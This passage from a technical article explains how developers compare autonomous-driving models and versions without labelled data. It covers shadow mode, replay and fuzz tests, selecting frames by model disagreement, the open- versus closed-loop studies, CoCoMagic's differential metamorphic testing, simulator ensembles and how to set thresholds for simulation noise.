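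These accounts establish that Tesla described such a programme, but they don't measure how many errors it finds. Tesla's *Article 39*, its 2026 submission for European approval of the driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised), bases its safety case on driving in which the software controlled the car. The overview lists collision rates, hard-braking events, tests on fixed routes and similar studies, but no shadow-mode comparison.

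According to Tesla, cars using the system had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. The company acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the scene. Drivers may switch the system on mainly where driving is easy. They also supervise it, so the collision rates measure the system and the driver together.

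Shadow mode would avoid the collision study's selection problem because the driver and the software face the same scene at the same moment. However, the software's choices are not carried out, so shadow mode cannot count the collisions they would have caused or prevented.

### Replay tests between releases

A developer can also compare a new version with an old one before installing the new one in any car. comma.ai's documentation, *Process replay*, describes an automatic test that feeds recorded driving through openpilot's separate programs and compares each program's output with a stored output from a "known good replay". The recordings include one for each make of car in the test. If an output changes, the developer has to check that the change was intentional. If it was, the developers store the new output as the reference.

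comma.ai's developers compare successive versions of their driving software, as Google's engineers do with ordinary software. This works best when the output isn't supposed to change, for example when a programmer reorganises code. The programs must then give exactly the same output for the same input, so comma.ai's developers first had to stop them from depending on the system clock. Because the programs repeat exactly, the tester doesn't have to allow for small differences, and any difference in output comes from the code.

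The nine programs on the documentation's list include those for planning, control and estimating the car's position, but not the one that runs the driving model. The planner receives the model's recorded output instead. The test can therefore show that the same predicted path now leads to a different steering command, but not that a retrained model predicts a worse path. Exact comparison would be useless for retrained models because their outputs would differ slightly from the old model's on almost every frame.

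Updating the reference is necessary but risky. A developer who accepts a change on bends may overlook a smaller, accidental change on straight roads. Once the new output becomes the reference, later tests will accept the mistake and flag any correction as a difference.

comma.ai also runs a test closer to McKeeman's original method. Openpilot and panda, the device that connects it to the car and enforces safety limits, each have their own code for interpreting the car's internal messages. A test generates random messages, gives them to both and compares the results. It exposed several bugs, including errors in how the software detected that the driver was pressing the brake pedal. Unlike a steering angle, the state of a brake pedal has one right value, so each disagreement proves that at least one piece of code is wrong.

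A comparison of learned models needs to tolerate small differences but still show serious ones. *Improving Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles*, Woven by Toyota's 2022 account of its own tools, describes how engineers record results for every sample and view two models' outputs side by side. The company considers average scores insufficient because they can hide failures in rare cases.

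Suppose a new model corrects 300 of an old model's errors on 100,000 frames but introduces 100 new ones. The error rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, and an average score shows only this net improvement. If the models choose between two options in each frame, comparing their choices frame by frame reveals all 400 changes. If the 100 new errors all involve cyclists, the developer may decide not to release the new model.

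### Choosing data to label

Developers can also use disagreement to choose which frames people should label for training. Fridman and colleagues call this the central idea of their work, and propose finding unusual cases automatically in this way and adding them to the training data. They tested whether disagreement was related to disengagements, but did not test whether a model trained on the selected cases would drive better.

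Tesla has described a selection process on a much larger scale. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of a 2021 talk by Karpathy, the fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers, which are rules for choosing which scenes a car collects for possible training. Tesla then labelled the scenes using human annotators, radar data and very large networks that were too slow to run in a car but could process recordings afterwards. It deployed new models in "ghost mode", watched their predictions and adjusted the triggers.

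A trigger could be a disagreement between two models or between a model and the driver, or something simpler, such as hard braking. A disagreement trigger works without anyone having to anticipate the kind of scene. For example, a rule for overturned lorries will never record a scene with an escaped horse, but two models may well react to the horse differently.

Labelling the scenes where the models disagree also helps show which model, if either, was right, which comparison alone cannot do. The large offline network can use later frames, in which a distant shape has become recognisable, so it has information that neither model had at the time. It may still make some of the same errors as the models in the car, so human annotators and radar measurements provide a more independent check.

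Selecting training frames by model disagreement can miss errors that the models share, and repeated use can make this worse. Suppose 1,000 frames show a rare road layout, and two models disagree on 600 of them and make the same mistake on the other 400. If the company labels the 600 and retrains both models, they may learn the layout well enough to correct the other 400 too. But if the 400 differ in some way, such as glare, the new labels won't cover them. The models will then agree more often, and the disagreement trigger will collect even fewer frames of this layout. Adding a random sample of the remaining frames keeps the training data from depending entirely on the models' disagreements.

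The selected frames also make a poor test set for other models. They are difficult for the two models that disagreed, and a third may do well on them only because it fails on different frames.

### What practitioners report

In a study published in July 2026, Song and colleagues interviewed practitioners at nine companies about how firms test driving systems and decide when they have tested enough. Participants described replaying recorded drives, reconstructing them in simulation and using them to create further scenarios. Neither shadow mode nor the comparison of two models as an oracle appears in the published findings.

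The companies may use these methods even though no participant mentioned them. The interviewers asked open questions about testing in general, and a one-hour conversation leaves out much of what a large company does. Seven of the nine participants were contacts of the researchers or of their earlier industrial partners, and the researchers did not inspect any company's tests. Still, if comparing models were the main way to test without labels, some of the nine would probably have mentioned it.

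The participants judged recorded and simulated driving by collisions, success rates, accuracy, comfort and the number of interventions. One participant described releasing a system in stages, with a mileage target for each stage. Another compared systems with human driving statistics, which also serve as a reference, but for overall rates instead of single decisions.

Several of the problems participants reported would also affect replay tests. One participant had trouble obtaining complete logs from vehicles, particularly from other regions, and some countries restrict sending such data abroad. A missing sensor stream may make a replay impossible or cause a difference that never occurred on the road. Another participant described occasional critical failures that engineers can't reproduce under identical conditions. If a system's output varies between two runs on the same input, a tester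 must measure that variation before attributing a difference to the new version.

Outsiders can't easily check how well any of these practices work. One participant told Song and colleagues that companies rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. To establish the value of shadow mode, a company would need to publish the number of miles driven, the number of disagreements, the share that reviewers judged to be software errors, and the errors found in a random sample of the remaining driving. *Arguing Machines* reports enough for readers to estimate its precision.

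### What a recording cannot show

In all these comparisons, the car never follows the background model's commands, so that model's mistakes cannot build up, and a bad model can look the same as a good one.

Suppose two models both steer 0.2 degrees too far left when the car is in the middle of a straight lane. For every metre that the car drifts left, model A steers 1 degree back to the right, and model B steers only 0.1 degrees back. If a car follows either model and settles on a steady course, it does so where the correction cancels the error:

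- With model A, the car settles 0.2/1 = 0.2 metres left of centre.
- With model B, it settles 0.2/0.1 = 2 metres left of centre, across the lane line.

Both models output 0.2 degrees left on every frame of a recording in which a careful driver stays in the middle of the lane. They agree perfectly, and both would also match the driver's steering within a tolerance of 1 degree. The models differ only when the car is off-centre, and the recording contains no such frames. This is one reason errors on recordings predict driving failures only imperfectly.

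Braking presents a similar problem. If a background model would have braked two seconds before the driver, it is impossible to tell from the recording whether this would have prevented a collision or caused one from behind. If the model would not have braked at all, the driver's braking soon slows the car and widens the gap to the vehicle ahead, so the model's next output may again be correct. Brad Ideas notes that Tesla's fleet tests new software mainly "in an instantaneous way".

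A disengagement also leaves open what the system would have done next, because the driver has taken over. Engineers can try to find out by continuing the drive in simulation, as Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* describes. The company, which sells simulation software, first runs the perception software on the recorded sensor data to find the other road users, then has the planning software drive a simulated car among them. Once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the tool has to recalculate the other road users' positions relative to it.

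Simulating the car's movement shows some of the consequences of the planner's decisions, but the perception software still works from the recorded car's viewpoint. If the simulated car moves a metre to the left, a real camera in that position might show a pedestrian behind a parked van who doesn't appear in the recording. And if the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, they won't react to the simulated car.

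Comparing successive versions can also miss errors that the versions share, and better replay software can't fix this. The versions usually learn from much of the same data and from labels produced by the same tools. In 2017, openpilot steered slightly to the right for months. comma.ai's engineers eventually traced much of the bias to the paths the models had learned to predict. The software that reconstructed those paths relied partly on gyroscopes, whose readings drifted in the same direction on every device as it warmed up.

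Two versions trained on those paths could have agreed with each other while both steered too far right. Comparing them with the reconstructed paths would not have revealed the error either, because the paths contained it too. In 2020, users complained that openpilot was crossing the inner line in long bends at night. Headlights on the lane markings had caused errors in the path-reconstruction software's output, and the models had again learned them. A version trained on corrected paths would have disagreed with its predecessors in those bends. A tester who compared it with four of them and trusted the majority would have blamed the only correct version.

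## Comparing systems in closed-loop simulation

In closed-loop simulation, the car follows the model's commands, which removes the main limit of recorded driving. But simulation takes far more computing time and makes two systems harder to compare. A tester would first want to know how much they can learn about a model's driving from its errors on recorded images.

### From steering errors to driving failures

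Errors on recordings are only moderately linked to performance in a simulator, as earlier sections showed. One reason is that averaging the errors ignores the order in which they occur. Suppose three models are each wrong by 0.5 degrees on every frame, at 20 frames per second. The car drives at 10 metres per second on a straight road, its axles are 2.8 metres apart, and no model corrects the car's course.

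| Direction of the error | Distance from the intended path after two seconds |
|---|---|
| Always left | 62 cm, and growing |
| Left for one second, then right for one second | 31 cm, and steady |
| Left and right on alternate frames | Less than 2 cm |

All three models would have the same average error on a recording. In closed-loop driving, the harm would also depend on how well each model steers back after the car drifts.

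Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used the commercial simulator PreScan to test steering networks from the Udacity challenge in open and closed loop. They measured the average steering error in the open-loop test and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane in the closed-loop test. Large steering errors always went with severe lane departures, but many lane departures occurred without a large average error. They concluded that open-loop testing is too optimistic because it doesn't show small errors building up.

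Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the study and questioned that explanation. The original study treated the steering angles of PreScan's autopilot, which has access to the road layout, as correct. But the autopilot and the network followed different paths, so the autopilot's angles weren't correct for the images the network received. The original study also averaged the error over each whole drive. If a model is 12 degrees off for the last three seconds of a one-minute drive and half a degree off before that, its average error is about 1.1 degrees, well below the 2.5 degrees that counted as a failure.

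For their own experiment, Stocco and colleagues used a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track printed on a mat, and a simulated copy of both. They trained two of the same network designs, Autumn and Chauffeur, once for the real car and once for the simulated one. All four models drove the track reliably under normal conditions. The researchers then altered the camera images during the drive in 18 ways, including noise, blur and fog, and each alteration made the car leave the road.

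They measured the steering error only over the three seconds before the car left the road. For each frame in that period, they took the correct angle from the most similar training image of the same part of the track. They also checked 18 stretches of normal driving for each model.

| Model and environment | Failures missed, out of 18 | False alarms, out of 18 | Agreement with the closed-loop result |
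|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulator | 2 | 0 | 94% |
| Chauffeur, simulator | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Autumn, model car | 2 | 4 | 83% |
| Chauffeur, model car | 0 | 5 | 86% |

When Stocco and colleagues averaged the error over whole drives in the simulator, as the original team had done, they missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. Most of the disagreement in the original study may therefore have come from how the original team measured the error.

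The researchers attributed Autumn's four false alarms on the model car to driving style. In one bend, the human driver had steered about 10 degrees to the right, while Autumn turned the wheels to their limit of about 16 degrees. In another case, Autumn began to steer left a few frames before the human had. The car stayed on the track both times.

However, Stocco and colleagues knew which stretches to examine, because the closed-loop run had already shown where the car left the road. They established that large steering errors come before most failures, but a tester with ordinary recordings doesn't know which stretches to examine. The 18 normal stretches for each model also came from a single lap, so they are weak evidence about false alarms.

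Neither study compared two models with each other, but the results suggest that scenes where two models disagree strongly on a recording are worth simulating. Scenes where they agree can also be worth simulating, because a model tested on a recording never has to recover from its own errors.

### What to compare once the runs diverge

Once two systems' cameras show different scenes, a tester can no longer compare the systems frame by frame. The tester can still compare results for the whole run, such as whether the car crashed, how close it came to a pedestrian or how far it strayed from its lane. Two different results may both be acceptable, so the tester needs a further rule to decide whether either system did something wrong.

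Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) use metamorphic relations as that rule in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*. Their tool, CoCoMagic, searches for scenes in which one version of a driving system breaks a relation more severely than another version does.

The researchers tested the method on InterFuser, a system that drives using cameras and lidar, in the CARLA simulator. The reference model was the version InterFuser's developers released. The updated version was the same model trained further on new data, which the researchers generated with the developers' tools. They didn't plant any faults in it, so anything it did worse was a side effect of ordinary retraining.

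The researchers took 11 relations from earlier studies. Five require the car to slow down when the tester does one of the following:

- adds a pedestrian at the roadside
- adds a pedestrian in front of the car
- adds a vehicle in front of the car
- changes day to night
- changes sunshine to rain

The other six apply when the car must avoid an obstacle. They require its steering to stay the same when the tester changes the car's speed, size or position, changes the obstacle's size or speed, or adds other road users. Some of these requirements are doubtful. Moving the car into another lane may change the best way round the obstacle, and a faster car needs less steering to move the same distance sideways.

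### Finding out which version got worse

Each version drives through the original scene and the altered one. CoCoMagic then calculates how far the version's behaviour falls short of what the relation requires, and counts the shortfall as zero if the relation holds. If E_old and E_new are the shortfalls of the reference and updated versions, the search looks for scenes with a large value of

|E_new − E_old|.

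The search ignores the sign of E_new − E_old because developers are interested in improvements as well as faults. The researchers restore the sign when they analyse the results, and a positive value means that the updated version did worse.

The sign provides information that a plain comparison of the two versions' behaviour can't. Suppose a relation requires the car to slow by at least 5 km/h when a pedestrian appears. Each cell for a version gives its speed in km/h, first without the pedestrian and then with.

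| Case | Old version | Updated version | Speed gap with the pedestrian | E_new − E_old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated version reacts too little | 30, 15 | 30, 28 | 13 | +3 |
| Old version reacts too little | 30, 28 | 30, 15 | 13 | −3 |
| Neither version reacts | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Updated version is slow from the start | 30, 20 | 18, 16 | 4 | +3 |

The speed gap is 13 km/h whichever version reacts too little. From the gap alone, a tester can't tell whether the faster version is driving too fast or the slower one is braking unnecessarily. The relation defines the expected reaction, and the sign of the speed difference shows which version fell short of it.

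If neither version reacts to the pedestrian, both break the relation by the same amount and the difference is zero. The search then gives the scene low priority, although both versions might hit the pedestrian. Shared mistakes are a familiar problem, but they are easy to find here because CoCoMagic has already calculated how far each version breaks the relation. A tester can list the scenes where both amounts are large.

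The sign can also mark the wrong version as worse. An updated version that drives slowly from the start has less speed to lose, so it breaks the relation even though it passes the pedestrian at 16 km/h and the old version passes at 20 km/h. This example shows that a violation need not indicate a safety-relevant problem, although Yousefizadeh and colleagues argue that it confirms one. Also checking the final speed and the distance to the pedestrian would expose such cases.

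### How CoCoMagic searches and what it found

CoCoMagic keeps two small populations, one of scenes and one of alterations such as "add a pedestrian here and make it rain". It pairs members of each population with some of the best and most varied members of the other, then runs both versions on every pair. The score of a scene or alteration is the largest difference produced by any pair it belongs to. The high scorers then produce the next round of candidates, as in other genetic algorithms. Keeping the populations separate lets CoCoMagic try a promising alteration in many scenes.

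The program also lowers the score of tests that look unlike normal driving. It compares them with about 800 scenes recorded while InterFuser drove through four simulated towns in eight kinds of weather.

Each search was limited to 500 scenario evaluations, at about two minutes per test case. Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran the search ten times and did the same with two simpler methods, one that chose scenes and alterations at random and a standard genetic algorithm that treated each scene and its alteration as a single unit. The table gives the results for the relations that require the car to slow down.

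| | CoCoMagic | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the versions' violations | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Highest difference reported | 3.80 | about 1.95 | about 2.35 |
| Average time per search | 7.4 hours | 9.0 hours | 8.9 hours |

With moderate requirements for severity and variety, CoCoMagic found nearly twice as many distinct cases as either alternative. The genetic algorithm did better only when the researchers accepted milder differences but required the scenes to be very unlike each other. Both simpler methods took longer because they produced more impossible scenes, such as those with overlapping objects, which took up time before the simulator rejected them. Results for the steering relations followed the same pattern.

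In one scene that CoCoMagic found, InterFuser crossed a junction in clear weather. CoCoMagic then added a pedestrian on the crossing and changed the weather to rain. The original version of InterFuser stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version hardly slowed and passed close to the pedestrian.

The experiment shows that CoCoMagic's search is good at finding large differences in violations. It doesn't show that combining relations with a comparison of versions finds more faults than either method alone, because all three searches used the same combined score. The paper doesn't report how many of the differences involved a collision or a near miss, and the experiment covered only one pair of versions in one simulator.

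When the search started from recorded scenes and penalised unusual ones, its tests were more realistic. Their average distance from the nearest recorded scene was 47% smaller than in a search that did neither. But the search also found 34% fewer distinct cases, and the average difference between the versions was 35% smaller. A developer about to release an update may prefer the realistic tests, while one looking for weaknesses early in development may prefer the search that finds more cases and larger differences.

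Hundreds of separate scenes are hard to learn from, so Yousefizadeh and colleagues used statistics to summarise them as about 30 short rules. According to these rules, the retrained version tended to do worse when it was moving slowly with a pedestrian very close on its left, and better when it was moving slowly in the dark. Four industry experts rated ten of the rules, giving them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test.

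The rules are only a rough guide. Their predictions of the difference between the versions were off by 0.71 on average, nearly half the average difference that CoCoMagic found. The researchers present them as starting points for investigation.

### What practitioners thought of it

In *From Research to Practice* (May 2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues presented CoCoMagic and 16 other published methods to 21 practitioners at one car company. The practitioners thought CoCoMagic could support regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. This was initial feedback on a presentation, and the paper doesn't report that anyone at the company tried the tool.

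The practitioners' comments on the other methods point to obstacles that CoCoMagic would also face. Many of the company's test scenes came from driving logs, and its software couldn't yet change them freely or run arbitrary simulations on a large scale. A search like CoCoMagic's has to move pedestrians, add vehicles and change the weather hundreds of times. The practitioners also doubted the realism of many generated scenes and thought some methods were too complicated to fit into their existing tools.

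In one comment, the practitioners valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a car can still handle, because differences in performance are clearest near that limit. This suggests that comparing versions would be most informative in those situations. For example, two versions may behave identically when a pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead, and both will fail at 5 metres, but at some distance in between, braking slightly later determines whether the car stops in time.

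Before the presentation, five practitioners rated the importance and urgency of 12 open questions about testing. How to establish that a simulation is credible scored 4.2 out of 5, behind only two questions about end-to-end systems, which scored 4.4 each.

### When the simulator causes the difference

Unlike a recorded image, a simulated drive may change from one run to the next. The driving system and the simulator are separate programs that exchange images and commands, and a small change in timing can make a command arrive one frame later. At a busy junction, that may decide whether the car pulls out ahead of another vehicle or waits. If a tester runs each version of the driving system once and gets different results, the simulator alone may have caused the difference.

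To allow for random variation in the simulator, Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran a test case twice more whenever its violation score exceeded 0.2, and used the median of the three scores. In CoCoMagic's main experiments, 412 differences between the versions initially exceeded 0.2. After the repeats, 53 of them (12.9%) no longer did, mostly because of this random variation.

The true share of alarms caused by noise may be higher, because the median includes the run that raised the alarm. Suppose a version normally obeys a relation in some scene, but noise pushes its score above 0.2 in one run out of ten. After such a run, the median stays above 0.2 if either of the two repeats is also high, which has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²). With three fresh runs, the chance of a median above 0.2 would be only 2.8%.

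The researchers also repeated only the runs with high scores, so if noise hid a real violation in the first run, they did not test that scene again.

### Comparing simulators instead of driving models

Repeating a run in the same simulator can't reveal a fault that the simulator produces every time. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, looked for such faults by reversing the usual comparison, keeping the driving model the same and changing the simulator. In one example, a lane-keeping model drives the same 70-metre road in three simulators. It stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in BeamNG and Donkey.

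MultiSim searches for roads on which a model fails in two simulators at once. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both simulators and the two give similar results. To check a failure, the researchers ran the model on that road five times in a third simulator and called the failure valid only if the car left its lane every time.

Sorokin and colleagues compared MultiSim with searches in a single simulator and with digital siblings, an earlier method by Biagiola and colleagues. Digital siblings runs a separate search in each of two simulators, repeats each search's tests in the other simulator, and combines the results at the end. According to Sorokin and colleagues, the earlier work found that two simulators together predicted failures in a digital twin, a detailed simulated copy of a physical car, better than either did alone.

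On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a single simulator. More than half of the failures found with a single simulator didn't recur reliably in the other two. The comparison slightly favours the two-simulator methods, because a failure from a single simulator had to recur in five runs in each of the other two simulators to count as valid.

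The averages don't show that a pair of simulators can work well for one driving model and badly for another. When the researchers searched with BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for a DAVE-2 model, but only 25% were valid for TCP, a model that also receives a planned route. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% valid failures.

Simulators, like driving models, can agree because they share the same errors. Udacity and Donkey may do so, since both run on the Unity game engine and use similar physics. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may still be real if only that simulator models the tyres correctly. Sorokin and colleagues call such a failure invalid, but they mean only that the other simulators didn't confirm it.

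A tester comparing two versions of a driving system could run both in two simulators and prioritize scenes where the same version does worse in both. Using a second simulator doubles the computing time but helps filter out differences that depend on one simulator's physics or graphics.

### The gap between simulation and the road

Simulators that agree with each other may still all differ from the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, October 2026) surveys 235 studies of this problem and distinguishes two ways it can mislead a tester. A simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, while one that is harder, or wrong in some other way, creates false alarms.

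The survey treats random variation between simulated runs as a separate problem. If a simulator's road surface has too much grip, a hundred runs will average out the random variation, but the car will still stop in too short a distance in all of them.

Of the 235 studies, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, usually by making scenes, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 measured effects in more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety. The research therefore offers limited guidance on which improvements in realism would change a test's result. Even when a simulator's images are realistic, tests run in it may be wrong about which version of a driving model is safer.

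Stocco and colleagues found that the gap between simulation and reality can affect one model much more than another, so it may not cancel out when both versions drive in the same simulator. They took 31 drives recorded on their physical track, used a generative network to make the images look like the simulator's, and measured how much each model's steering error changed. If the brakes are a little too strong for both versions, though, the better one may still come out ahead.

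For models trained on real images, the change was below the threshold in 90% of drives for Chauffeur but only 39% for Autumn. Autumn could therefore lose a comparison in the simulator because it performs poorly on simulated images, even if it steers just as well on the real track. The risk is greatest when one version was trained on simulated images and the other on real ones. Testers can check for it by running both versions on a sample of real recordings and seeing whether the same one does better.

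### Running each system against itself

Random variation is easier to deal with than the gap between simulation and reality because a tester can measure it directly. Before comparing system A with system B, the tester runs each one more than once in the same scene. Any difference between runs of the same system is noise, and a difference between A and B counts only if it is larger than that noise.

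1. Choose one measurement for the whole run, such as the car's greatest distance from the lane centre.
2. Run each system several times in the same scenes with the same settings, and record the gaps between runs of the same system.
3. Set a threshold for each system that 99% of these gaps fall below.
4. Compare A with B, and flag a scene only if the gap between them exceeds both thresholds.
5. Run the flagged scenes again, and leave out the runs that caused the flag.

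Suppose the greatest distance from the lane centre varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 cm for both systems. The gap between two runs of the same system then has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14 cm. If the variation follows a bell curve, 99% of such gaps are below 36 cm. A difference of 30 cm between single runs of A and B would not count as evidence that the systems differ. If the tester runs each system five times and compares the averages, the threshold falls to about 16 cm, and the same difference would count.

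The fresh runs in the last step matter because noise alone will flag about five of 500 scenes at a 99% threshold, and a search that favours large differences will select those scenes. A second, independent test at the same threshold would remove nearly all of these false positives.

Relations such as CoCoMagic's need a higher threshold because each version has to drive both the original scene and the altered one, so each score depends on four runs instead of two. If every run has the same independent variation, the standard deviation of the combined difference is 20 cm in this example, and the threshold for single runs rises to about 52 cm.

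Crashes need the same treatment, although they look like clear results. If a system crashes in 40% of its runs in some scene, two runs of that system will have different outcomes 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. If each system is run once and A crashes but B doesn't, that is therefore very weak evidence that B is better. Even 6 crashes in 10 runs for A and 2 in 10 for B are not conclusive, because if the systems were equally good, chance would split 8 crashes at least that unevenly about 17% of the time.

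The amount of noise also depends on the scene. A car on an empty straight road may follow almost the same path every time, while a car joining heavy traffic at a junction may find a gap in one run and miss it in the next. A threshold based on noise from the straight road would be far too low for the junction, so the tester should measure the noise again in each flagged scene.

A system whose results vary a lot from run to run may have a problem, even if it does no worse on average than the other. To find out whether the simulator is responsible, the tester can replace the driving system with a fixed list of steering and braking commands. If the car still ends up in different places, at least some of the variation comes from the simulator. If it follows the same path every time, the driving system or its connection to the simulator is the more likely cause.

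These checks take simulation time away from new scenes. At CoCoMagic's rate of about two minutes per test case, checking 40 flagged scenes ten times each would take around 13 hours on one simulator. A tester can shorten this by starting with two or three repeats and continuing only with scenes where the difference persists, as long as the final decision is based on runs that were not used to select those scenes.
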